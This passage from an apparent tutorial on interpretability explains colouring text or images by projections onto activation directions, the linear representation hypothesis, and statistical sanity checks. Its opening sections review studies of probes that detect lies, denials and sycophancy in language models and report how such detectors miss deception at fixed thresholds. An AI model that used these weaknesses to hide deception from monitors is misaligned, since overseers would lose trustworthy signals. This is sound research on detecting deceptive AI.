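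Punctuation can be unusual even without massive activations. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that newlines and punctuation received 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention per occurrence as content words, although their values in the massive-activation channels were not unusual. Removing those channels may therefore leave some full stops too bright. But leaving out all punctuation would be a mistake, because the colon before a reply was one of the most informative tokens in the emotion study.

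### Directions that follow topic or wording

Al Zami and colleagues give an example of a direction that seems to detect lies but responds to wording. In one of their datasets, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. They built a direction from roles that falsely deny knowledge and roles that are honest about what they know. The direction flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials.

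The overall balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) was 91%. However, a detector for the words "I do not know" could score just as well, because nearly all the lies were denials, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers.

They then compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." The role directions had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72, no better than the best random directions. A different direction had an AUROC of 0.79. The researchers computed it by placing the same denial after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could answer, so the wording of the reply could not separate the groups. The questions still differed, and a text classifier could tell the two kinds apart 95% of the time.

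Scores on the Assistant Axis also depend on topic. Lu and colleagues could predict 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's score from the content of the user's latest message alone. Requests for practical help kept the score high, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature lowered it. A low score may therefore mean that the model's character has changed, that the conversation has turned to a subject that lowers the score, or both.

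Colouring the same words in two different contexts is useful because any difference in colour must come from the context. Bajwa and Poesio did this with a sentence about Pluto, once after a system prompt describing an honest assistant and once after one describing a deceptive assistant. They scored only the 7 tokens of the statement, out of 56, because the system prompt contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", which would have made the task trivial.

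### Averaging over a response

Many of these studies average the scores over a whole response, which can hide a short but important passage. If 5 tokens in a 100-token reply score 8 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.4, the same as for a reply in which every token scores 0.4. The two replies look different when each token is coloured by its score.

Bajwa and Poesio compared averaging over tokens with using only the last scored token. Their sycophantic and candid replies shared a template and usually differed in one word near the end, so averaging weakened the signal. On new arithmetic examples, a difference-of-means direction had an AUROC of 0.88 with the last token and 0.80 with the average. When they looked for high-stakes situations in conversations, the evidence was spread over the text and averaging did better, with 0.74 against 0.69.

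The average also depends on which tokens it includes. Bajwa and Poesio left out formatting markers because they are the same in every conversation and made up 53% of the tokens in the high-stakes training examples.

### Where red begins

Treating red text as a warning means choosing a threshold, and a threshold that works on the texts used to make the direction may fail on other texts. Bajwa and Poesio's averaged classifier separated held-out facts perfectly. But on role-played lies, with the threshold set to flag 1% of the honest answers, it flagged only 7.8% of the lies.

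Ordinary text can also be a poor basis for a threshold. Al Zami and colleagues used the dataset of denials to test a classifier trained on honest and deceptive instructions. It usually ranked lies above honest answers (AUROC 0.94), but it detected none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to everyday requests. This can happen when all the scores in a dataset are lower than usual. If the threshold is 5, and the lies score about 3 and the honest answers about 1, the ranking is perfect but nothing turns red.

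Setting a separate threshold for each dataset, so that it flags 1% of that dataset's honest answers, avoids this problem. Even then, none of the six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies, averaged over a model's datasets.

Reading the highest-scoring passages in ordinary documents is useful before choosing a threshold. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier to detect emotions that a speaker feels but may not show. On held-out dialogues, it picked the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. But in a large collection of natural documents, its highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. Scores there were very low overall, yet a colour scale stretched to fit them would still have turned some words red.

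## When a direction carries meaning and when it does not

All the maps so far depend on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Researchers use this name for several claims of different strength. Some are well supported and at least one is false, so it matters which claims a particular map depends on.

### What the hypothesis claims

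*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition of a linear representation. Each feature has its own direction, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature, as in the layer model by Garg and colleagues. Only the way features are stored has to be linear. Working out whether a photograph contains a dog takes many nonlinear steps, but the network then records the answer by adding a multiple of one vector. Elhage and colleagues find this plausible because networks consist mostly of weighted sums, and a single weighted sum can read a feature stored this way.

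The formulation doesn't specify how many features it covers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) adopts a distinction from Smith's 2024 post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. In the strong version, networks represent all their features as directions, while in the weak version they represent some of them that way. One counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute because anyone can reply that the counterexample isn't one of the features represented as directions. A commenter on Smith's post adds that people often rescue the strong version too, by making the definition of "feature" vaguer.

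Park and colleagues, who proposed the causal inner product, divide the hypothesis by what someone does with the direction. They take pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", and distinguish three claims:

- **Subspace:** the differences within all the pairs lie along one line, so "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man".
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept from the activation vector.
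- **Intervention:** adding a vector changes the concept in the model's output.

The third claim usually comes with the condition that adding the vector for one attribute must leave the probabilities of unrelated attributes unchanged. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) includes this condition in its definition.

A map made from two references depends on the subspace claim, because the difference between the references is useful only if it recurs elsewhere. Interpreting the map's colours depends on the measurement claim. A map cannot test the intervention claim. The claims can also hold along different vectors, as with writing and reading vectors.

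### Proofs for the last layer, maps from the middle

Park and colleagues show that their three claims fit together under a suitable inner product. Their proof starts from the model's output step, where the dot products of the text vector λ with the word vectors determine the next-word probabilities. Nothing else happens to λ after the last layer, so a step along any direction changes each word's dot product in proportion to the size of the step. The proof doesn't cover the many layers of attention and nonlinear functions that follow an activation in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues therefore object when researchers cite these proofs to justify work on intermediate layers. Most colour maps use intermediate layers, including those of the maze solver's halfway layer and of emotions two-thirds of the way through a language model.

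The proofs do not cover intermediate layers, yet Lee and colleagues report that probes and added vectors tend to work best there. In one study of six properties, including hallucination and sycophancy, both worked best at layer 15 of 28. The non-linear representations in their survey appeared most often in the last layer. They list the reason as an open problem.

Another survey, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), describes a 2024 theorem that applies under certain conditions. If two models assign the same probabilities to every output, a linear property that holds in one also holds in the other. Separately trained models never agree that closely, so the theorem gives little reason to expect a direction found in one model to have a counterpart in another.

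Lee and colleagues conclude that "is the hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question. They want every claim to name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. The feature is linearly represented in that layer if, for some weights W and constant b, Wx + b predicts it from the layer's activations x with an average error on the dataset below a stated tolerance. Whether the model uses the feature is a separate question, and answering it requires an intervention.

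Each of the four items can change the answer. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. Two language models represented the relation between a country and its capital linearly, but not the relation between a company and its chief executive, apparently because countries and their capitals appeared together more often in the training data. The same name can also refer to two different features. One study of "gender" turned "king" into "queen", and another looked at bias in sentences about nurses. By December 2025, Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the hypothesis's name, many of which assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method.

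### Black and white, mine and yours

The best-known example of how much the choice of feature matters is a network trained on Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board and flip each other's discs. The network receives only the list of moves so far and learns to predict which moves are legal. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that a non-linear probe could read the state of the board from the activations, while linear probes did poorly. This seemed to show clearly that the network represented the board non-linearly.

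In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the question from whether each square was black, white or empty to whether it held a disc of the player about to move ("mine"), a disc of the opponent ("yours") or nothing.

| Method | Accuracy at the first layer measured | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most likely state | 61.8% | 61.8% |
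| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear probe, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The 75% is even less impressive than it looks. Nearly half of the squares are empty on average over a game, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would score about 73%.

To see why the first question fails, suppose the network records "mine" at a square by adding a vector m and "yours" by subtracting it. For a black disc, it adds m when black is about to move and subtracts m when white is. Over a whole game the additions and subtractions cancel, so black and white discs have the same average and the difference of means is zero. If the user takes both references from black's turns, the direction is correct, but at white's turns the map shows every disc in the wrong colour. A non-linear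 probe can succeed because it can combine "mine" with whose turn it is.

Nanda and colleagues also tested the directions by intervention. They added the vector for "mine" to turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it. But in the late game, the network often computed the legal moves before it had computed the whole board, so it must also use other methods.

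*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same figures for "mine" and "yours", 90.8% to 99.5%. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and found that all of them learned the layout of the board. This makes it less likely the original result was specific to one network, though it is stronger evidence about what the models learn than about directions.

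### Directions that match human ratings

An Othello network is small and performs only one task. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) tested middle layers of ordinary language models with what amounts to a ranking by projection. For each of 32 scales, such as soft–hard or beautiful–ugly, they took the difference of means over ten pairs of opposites. They then projected 360 other words onto each direction and compared the scores with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans.

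The correlations ranged from just above 0.3 for the weakest scale to above 0.8 for the strongest, so the directions accounted for between about a tenth and about two-thirds of the variation in human ratings. This is good evidence for the weak version, because the ratings come from outside the model and were not used to make the directions. The weakest correlation also shows that a direction can be a poor measure of its scale even when it is made with the same care as the others.

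The 32 directions overlapped heavily. Three principal components explained more than 70% of the variance in the words' scores, so 32 maps would mostly repeat three patterns. Pushing a word along one direction also changed the model's judgement of it on other scales, roughly in proportion to the cosine between the directions. For example, pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" also made the model rate it as softer. This would break the condition that unrelated attributes stay unchanged, but the survey suggests that beauty and softness are related.

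### Seven days on a circle

The strong version, that every feature is a single direction, fails for the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped the directions of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and looked at the activations each group reproduced. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the seven days lay on a circle in calendar order, and so did those for the twelve months.

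Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude can be split, so it makes sense to map each separately. The two coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1 can't be split, because each restricts the other. For example, if the first is 1, the second has to be 0.

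Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle for questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In early layers, they moved the point on the circle to a different day and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. This affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector.

We can see what a projection map does with the circle by placing the days of the week evenly on a circle of radius 1 and taking Monday and Thursday as references.

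| Day | Position t from Monday to Thursday | Distance from Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0 |
| Sunday | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Tuesday | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| Saturday | 0.50 | 1.56 |
| Wednesday | 0.72 | 1.56 |
| Friday | 0.90 | 1.95 |
| Thursday | 1 | 1.95 |

Projecting the days of the week onto a line with Thursday as the reference loses their cycle. Saturday's colour is exactly halfway between Tuesday's and Wednesday's. Friday is almost the same colour as Thursday because they are neighbours, but Sunday is closer in colour to Monday than Tuesday is only because Thursday is the reference. Other references would give a different order but have the same problem, because projecting a loop onto a line always lays one half over the other.

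Distance from Monday is more informative because it gives the number of days between Monday and each other day, but it doesn't show whether the day comes before or after. Adding a second direction at right angles to the first supplies this missing information, since Tuesday and Wednesday lie on one side of the line from Monday to Thursday, and Friday, Saturday and Sunday lie on the other. A map could then set the hue by the angle around the circle, using a colour scale that ends on the colour it starts with.

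The circle lies in a plane spanned by two directions, so it is compatible with some forms of linearity. Engels and colleagues accept that their features are linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and they reject only the claim that one dimension is always enough.

### Nested shells and spirals

Lee and colleagues list other counterexamples, including a recurrent network (an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time) that encodes a token's position in concentric layers. If the position sets the distance from a centre, no single direction can show it. A point on a shell of radius 2 can score anything from −2 to 2, depending on where it lies, and this range includes every score possible on a shell of radius 1, from −1 to 1. Colouring by distance from the centre would separate the shells.

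Some language models arrange numbers in a spiral when they add two-digit numbers. A spiral is partly linear, so whether the map puts the numbers in order depends on which two are used as references. Suppose the spiral has a radius of 5, rises by 1 for every number, and completes a turn every ten numbers. Then 13 is directly above 3, the line between them runs straight up, and the map puts all the numbers in order. But 3 and 8 are on opposite sides, so the line between them runs mostly across the spiral. On that map, 3 scores 0, 8 scores 1, and 13 scores 0.4, which places it between them. A user who tried only 3 and 8 might wrongly conclude that the network has no direction for size.

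### Circles that come from compression

A circle can appear even when every feature is one-dimensional. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress and then reconstruct lists showing which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text. The network compresses each list into far fewer numbers, such as 1,000, and its design gives each word one direction.

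In the text, January occurs with December and February more often than with August. When dimensions are scarce, the network gives words that occur together similar directions, because one word then helps to reconstruct the other. As a result, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in their first two principal components. But the months take up more than those two dimensions, and a linear decoder recovered each month with an R² of 0.98. For such a network, a separate map for each month is a better choice than a single map of the year. The circle also disappeared when the network had more dimensions.

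Prieto and colleagues distinguish circles that come from correlations in the data from circles that a network needs for a calculation. They trained a network to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, using data with no correlations that could produce a circle. Keeping only the directions that encode the sine and cosine of each number's angle left the accuracy at 94%, and removing those directions reduced it to 3%. To tell the two kinds of circle apart, they suggest checking whether neighbours on the circle tend to occur together in the data.

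They demonstrated the compression effect on the months of the year, not the days of the week. The interventions by Engels and colleagues suggest that models use the weekday circle, but a 2026 study by Feucht and others found that models can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without computing with it. Whether they compute with the weekday circle is still an open question.

### Nothing between Monday and Tuesday

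Even if a circle passes through the points for the seven days of the week, the arcs between them may not represent the time of day or anything else. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that they represent the time of day, since "very early" moved a day slightly towards the previous one and "very late" towards the next. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) repeated the test with controls. Clock times moved the days by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the days about as much as clock times did.

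They then moved the activation at the weekday in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving it halfway to the next or previous day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02. The main direction for clock time was at 88 degrees to the plane of the circle. A push of the same size outside the plane, along the difference between late and early, changed the prediction by one to two hours. So the same activation vector stores the time of day along an ordinary direction and the day of the week in some other way.

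Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states. When they moved the activation around the circle in an early layer, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They concede that part of this pattern comes from the output scores of the weekday names, and that separate states are most likely for a concept with only seven values. A continuous property such as colour may behave differently.

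They found that when a sentence left it unclear which of two days was meant, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle instead of along the arc. When the two days were equally likely, it was 21–27% closer to the centre. On the map from Monday to Thursday, a Monday that is 25% closer to the centre scores 0.125, slightly more than Sunday, so text coloured by this map would show uncertainty about the day as a different day.

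The other result is that the words before a weekday mostly shifted the vectors for all seven days together. In web text, vectors for the same weekday were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. Gupta and colleagues replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracted the average of the seven resulting vectors from each one. The scatter fell to 0.23, and the days formed seven distinct clusters. Colouring by distance from an average Monday would therefore mix up many days unless the user first removes the shared shift.

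### Concepts as regions in DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 directions on the image model DINOv2. Many of the directions were useful. Some came in nearly opposite pairs that represented the two ends of one property, as a diverging colour scale assumes. Others helped with classifying images but responded everywhere except on the object. In a picture of a rabbit, a map coloured by one of these directions would be dark on the rabbit and bright around it, so a user looking for rabbits might well discard it.

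But the directions were more alike than the standard account predicts, and the patches of an image formed a smooth, connected cloud even after Fel and colleagues removed position. They propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis instead. In this account, a layer has groups of typical points called archetypes. There might be one group for animals, another for colours and a third for textures. Each active group contributes a weighted average of its archetypes,

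w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …, with every weight at least 0 and all the weights adding up to 1,

and the activation vector is the sum of the contributions from a few active groups. A patch could be mostly rabbit among the animals, brown among the colours and fluffy among the textures. All the weighted averages in a group fill a convex region, which is a shape without dents or holes whose corners are archetypes. Adding every point of one region to every point of another gives a Minkowski sum, hence the name.

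The main difference from the linear account is that a concept has a limit. Suppose the archetype for dogs is at (0, 0), the one for rabbits is at (4, 0) and the one for squirrels is at (5, 3). On the line from dog to rabbit, where the dog scores 0 and the rabbit scores 1, the squirrel scores 1.25, so a projection map would rank it as more rabbit-like than the rabbit archetype. Ranking by distance from the rabbit archetype instead puts the rabbit first, the squirrel second (3.2 away) and the dog third (4 away).

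Directions can still be useful in this account. In the example, the rabbit's weight is (x₁ − 1.67x₂)/4, where x₁ and x₂ are the two coordinates. This linear score is 1 for the rabbit and 0 for the other two archetypes. Such a score exists whenever a group has few enough archetypes for the number of dimensions it occupies. This is true of three corners in a plane but not of seven, as with the weekdays.

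Part of the argument for the hypothesis is that an attention layer's output automatically has the required form. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds the outputs of its heads. However, the vectors that a head averages come from the image it is processing, so this doesn't show that all images share fixed archetypes, such as one for rabbits.

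Fel and colleagues also give three kinds of experimental evidence:

- A straight line between two patch vectors soon left the region where real patches lie, while a path through neighbouring patches stayed close to it. Many curved or clumpy clouds would give the same result. A single Minkowski sum of convex regions would actually contain the whole straight line, so the explanation also needs different images to use different groups.
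- Ten archetypes per image reproduced its patches with less error than the sparse autoencoder did. The comparison is uneven, because the archetypes were specific to each image and the autoencoder had one set of directions for all images.
- The archetypes fell into clusters that tended to be active together, as the idea of groups predicts.

Fel and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say that other geometries could produce the same patterns. They also prove that the activations of one layer generally don't determine the regions, since different sets of regions can add up to the same shape. Finding the archetypes would require more information, such as the attention weights and the activations of earlier layers. So a user can't yet look up the rabbit archetype and colour patches by their distance from it.

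### Which changes leave a representation the same?

People who disagree about the hypothesis are sometimes talking about different things. Yao and colleagues argue that it is a family of claims, each of which depends on which changes to the activations count as only rewriting the same representation. If doubling one channel and halving the weights that read it would leave a network's output unchanged, a claim about the network should be true both before and after the change.

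Suppose two references are at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and two pixels are at p = (3, 0) and q = (0, 2). The dot products with the difference between the references are 3 for p and 2 for q, so p ranks higher. Tripling the second channel moves the second reference to (1, 3) and q to (0, 6). The dot products become 3 for p and 18 for q, so q now ranks higher. The pixel closer to the first reference also changes. Before the tripling it was q, at distance 2 against 3 for p, and afterwards it is p, at distance 3 against 6 for q.

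Changing a probe's weights from (1, 1) to (1, 1/3) avoids this by restoring the old scores of 3 and 2. When the channel is scaled up, the difference between two activations grows with it, but the probe's weight has to shrink to keep the scores the same. Yao and colleagues therefore treat activation differences and probe weights as different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers.

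Their argument sorts claims by how much change they survive:

| Claim | Survives any reversible linear change | Survives rotation and uniform scaling | Survives rotation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear probe can read the feature | yes | yes | yes |
| The weekdays lie in a plane | yes | yes | yes |
| The weekdays lie on a circle | no, it may become an ellipse | yes | yes |
| p ranks above q along the line between two references | no | yes | yes |
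| p is closer than q to a reference | no | yes | yes |
| p is within 4 units of a reference | no | no | yes |

The hyperbrush, in the last row, is the most fragile of these ways of colouring because its radius is fixed. The column that applies depends on where in the network the activations come from. The first column applies to attention keys, because they can be stretched without changing the network's output.

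A user with only one trained network may not mind if a claim about its geometry fails after retraining, because the geometry is still a fact about that network. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they ask anyone who draws a more general conclusion to show that the geometry stays the same after retraining.

### What to expect from direction and from nearness

If activations are sums of independent features, colouring by direction should work better than colouring by nearness, because a score along the right reading vector depends on only one feature, while distance depends on all of them. Suppose the features have perpendicular directions of length one. Two patches that match on the feature of interest but differ by 1 in each of nine others are √9 = 3 apart. Two patches that differ by 2 in only the feature of interest are 2 apart, so nearness would group the wrong pair.

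The other accounts give nearness more of a role:

| How the network represents the property | Colouring by direction | Colouring by nearness to a reference |
|---|---|---|
| As one direction | The score follows the property from any starting point | Other properties get mixed in |
| As a circle | One direction overlays the two halves, and two directions show the whole circle | Shows how far apart two values are, but not on which side |
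| As separate states | In-between colours have no in-between meaning | Finds the states once the user removes the shift due to context |
| As a region around archetypes | Works between the references but can mislead beyond them | Peaks at the archetype, but other groups of archetypes also affect the distance |

The first and last rows lead to different predictions about pixels that score well above 1. If "striped" is a direction, patches beyond the striped reference should have bolder or denser stripes. If it is a region, they should look no more striped than the reference, or show something else. The answer can differ between properties in the same layer, as it did for the hour and the day of the week.

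## Checks that leave the network unchanged

A clear projection map proves little on its own, because the method separates the two references even in a layer of pure noise.

### A clear map from pure noise

Suppose the maze solver's halfway layer contains only noise, with each of its 256 pixels holding 128 independent values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The user picks two pixels, a and b, and draws the direction u from a to b. As in the earlier noise calculation, the difference b − a is about √(2 × 128) = 16 long.

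The scores of a and b differ by exactly this length. Because the two vectors are about equally long, their scores lie on opposite sides of zero, each about 8 from it (16/2 = √(128/2) = 8).

The other 254 pixels were not used to choose u. Each of their scores is a weighted sum of 128 independent values, and the squared weights add up to 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of 1. About 99.7% of them lie between −3 and 3, so on average fewer than one pixel falls outside that range. The references stand out by eight standard deviations, even though the layer contains no information.

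The next table compares this with the earlier example, in which wall and floor pixels differ by a vector of length 10 and also vary by 1 in every channel. Scores are relative to the centre.

| Layer | Floor reference | Other floor pixels | Other wall pixels | Wall reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | −8 | 0 ± 1 | 0 ± 1 | 8 |
| Walls and floors differ by 10 | −9.4 | −2.65 ± 1 | 2.65 ± 1 | 9.4 |

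The references look almost the same in both layers. Only the other pixels reveal whether the direction has anything to do with walls.

In a real convolutional layer, noise would look even more convincing, because neighbouring pixels are correlated. If b's neighbours have a correlation of 0.5 with it in every channel, they score about 4. The map then has a soft bright patch around b and a dark one around a, which are easy to mistake for regions of the maze.

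Using more references weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. With n noise pixels on each side, the means of the two groups are 16/√n standard deviations apart along the direction. For n = 16 the gap is 4 standard deviations, so a random reference from the first group outscores one from the second 99.8% of the time. For n = 100 it still does so 87% of the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar problem in brain imaging, where some studies found spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour because their analyses were not independent. For example, researchers chose a brain region and measured its correlation on the same data.

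The checks below are in rough order of effort.

| Check | Number to report | Result that should worry the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pixels and new inputs | AUROC on pixels not used for the direction | Near 0.5, or much lower on new inputs |
| Other references of the same kind | Correlation between the maps | Near 0 |
| Random directions and shuffled labels | Share of these that do at least as well | More than 5% |
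| Untrained network | The same score for 20 or more sets of random weights | Random weights do about as well |
| Known labels | AUROC or overlap, next to that of a trivial map | No better than the trivial map |
| Readers who don't know the hypothesis | How often they predict scores correctly | Just as often with maps of random directions |

### Held-out pixels and new inputs

Before making the map, the user marks some squares that will not serve as references, such as 20 of wall and 20 of floor. These should be far enough from the references that their windows don't overlap. The user then reports the AUROC for separating the marked wall squares from the marked floor squares. With 20 of each, the AUROC expected by chance is 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so a value below about 0.68, two standard deviations above 0.5, could be luck.

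The user then keeps the direction fixed and scores other mazes. This is a stronger test than scoring more pixels from the same image, since those share its lighting, layout and borders. New inputs are most useful when two explanations predict different maps for them, as when Mini and colleagues moved the cheese.

Researchers often skip this step with other kinds of map. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about game-playing agents. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experiments. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

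Atrey and colleagues then tested several plausible claims themselves. In Breakout, a game about knocking out bricks with a ball, the saliency map was bright around a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. But the area got dimmer when they moved the bricks left and brighter when they moved them right, so the brightness depended heavily on location.

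In another game, Amidar, enemies closer to the player seemed brighter. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04. Measuring the pattern was enough to cast doubt on it. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for exploring but not for explaining, and recommend stating what is salient, what the agent has learned and what behaviour should result. For a projection map, a testable claim could be "in new mazes, wall pixels score higher than floor pixels along u". The user should write this claim down before scoring the new mazes.

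### Redrawing the direction from other references

If the map shows walls, using a different wall pixel and floor pixel as references should produce a similar map. The user repeats this with, say, 20 new pairs, preferably from different mazes, computes the correlations between the maps without any pixel that served as a reference, and reports their median and range.

In the noise layer, two maps made from different pairs of references have a correlation of about 0, give or take 0.1. In the layer where walls and floors differ by 10, the correlation is about 0.91, even though the cosine between the two directions is only 0.28. Each direction is largely noise from its own two references, but that noise is spread over dimensions in which the pixels hardly vary, so it has little effect on the scores. It is therefore better to compare the maps than the directions, because a low cosine could lead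 a user to discard a good map.

Both references have to change. If the user keeps a and replaces b with b′, the two differences share a, and in pure noise their cosine is

(b − a) · (b′ − a) / (16 × 16) ≈ ‖a‖² / 256 = 128 / 256 = 0.5

The maps then have a correlation of about 0.5 without any meaning behind them.

If the maps fall into two sets, with high correlations within each set and low correlations between them, the references may contain two kinds of thing, like the bags with and without raised straps. Even if all the correlations are high, the references may share a confound, such as brightness.

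### Random directions and shuffled labels

This check asks how well a direction chosen without the hypothesis would have done. The user draws B random directions, scores the same held-out pixels with each, and counts the k directions that separate wall from floor at least as well as the original. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the standard formula for the resulting p-value:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

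With 20 random directions, the smallest possible value is 1/21 = 0.048, which is just enough for the usual 5% threshold.

The random directions may separate the groups better than expected. In the layer where walls and floors differ by 10, a random direction typically has a cosine of 0.09 with the difference. This puts the two groups 0.9 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of about 0.73 (or 0.27 if the direction points the other way). An AUROC of 0.75 from the chosen references would therefore be only slightly better than a typical random result, even though it is well above 0.5.

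Directions through the activations of two random pixels are a stricter control, because they follow the shape of the real data. But if half of the pixels are wall and half are floor, about half of the pairs contain one of each. These pairs recreate the direction being tested, so a good map seems to fail. Using only pairs of two wall pixels or two floor pixels avoids this problem.

For a difference of means, the user can instead shuffle which references belong to which group. This needs several references on each side, since shuffling one against one can only reverse the map. Some shuffles still leave more walls in one group than in the other. With 16 references on each side, a split of ten walls and six floors against six walls and ten floors gives a direction whose cosine with the correct direction is 0.53, as high as a single pair of clicks gives. Its AUROC would be almost 1, like that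 of the unshuffled direction. The distance between the group means on held-out pixels separates the two directions better, since it is 5.3 standard deviations for the shuffled direction and 9.3 for the unshuffled one.

The random-set test for concept activation vectors uses the same idea. It is needed because the top sentences for random directions in BERT looked as coherent as those for real neurons.

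The control also has to include any searching the user did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces this with 300 film reviews and a BERT model with random weights. In its grid of layers and principal components, several coloured cells mark "significant" correlations with sentiment. A correction for multiple tests would probably remove them.

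A user who tries 30 pairs of references and publishes the clearest map should compare it with the best of 30 random directions. In pure noise, with 20 held-out pixels of each kind, the best of 30 typically has an AUROC of about 0.7 if the user accepts maps in either orientation.

Searching a large library of directions is riskier still, because some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 73,728 directions on one layer of a Gemma model. In one version they fixed the directions at random values and trained only the remaining parts. For each concept, such as the topic of a news story, they picked the direction whose activation differed most between texts with and without the concept. The best random direction classified the texts with an accuracy of 0.70, the same as the best trained one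 at that setting.

The study's other results are less clear-cut. Automated descriptions of the directions scored 0.88 in a nearly random version and 0.90 in a fully trained one. But the "nearly random" directions could turn by up to 37 degrees during training, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a learned feature, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in that layer. When Korznikov and colleagues used the directions to edit facts in the model's output, fixed random directions did worse than trained ones, scoring 0.57–0.62 against 0.72–0.74.

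### The same map from an untrained network

A direction can pass all the checks so far even if training contributed nothing to it, because a convolutional layer with random weights still responds differently to a dark wall and a light floor. To find out how much training contributes, the user replaces the network's weights with at least 20 different sets of random weights, each time picking references at the same places and making the map again.

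Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues made the check well known in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised an image classifier's weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new saliency map with the original. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative derivatives on the way back through the network, stayed the same even when all the weights were random. These unchanged maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without using a network.

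In some other maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were given random weights. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar, but when signs were included, the correlation fell to about zero almost at once. Because the sign of a projection map has a meaning, the user should report the signed correlation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats the test on a newer kind of network and reports both rank and Pearson correlation. The maps were more similar by Pearson correlation.

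Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training examples. This control keeps the general effects of training and removes only what the network could learn from the correct labels, but it requires a full training run.

Maps made directly from activations need this check just as much. In *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, Cao and Wu (2021) summed the channels at each position of a layer. Apart from a constant factor, each sum is the projection onto the direction that weights every channel equally. They used the positions with above-average sums to predict a box around the main object. A prediction counted as correct if its overlap with the true box (the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover) was at least 50%.

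| Source of the box | ImageNet photographs | Photographs of birds |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image, with no network | 38.8% | 19.1% |
| Convolutional network, random weights | 48.2% | 41.8% |
| Convolutional network, trained | 51.9% | 44.8% |
| Vision transformer, random weights | 40.5% | 31.9% |
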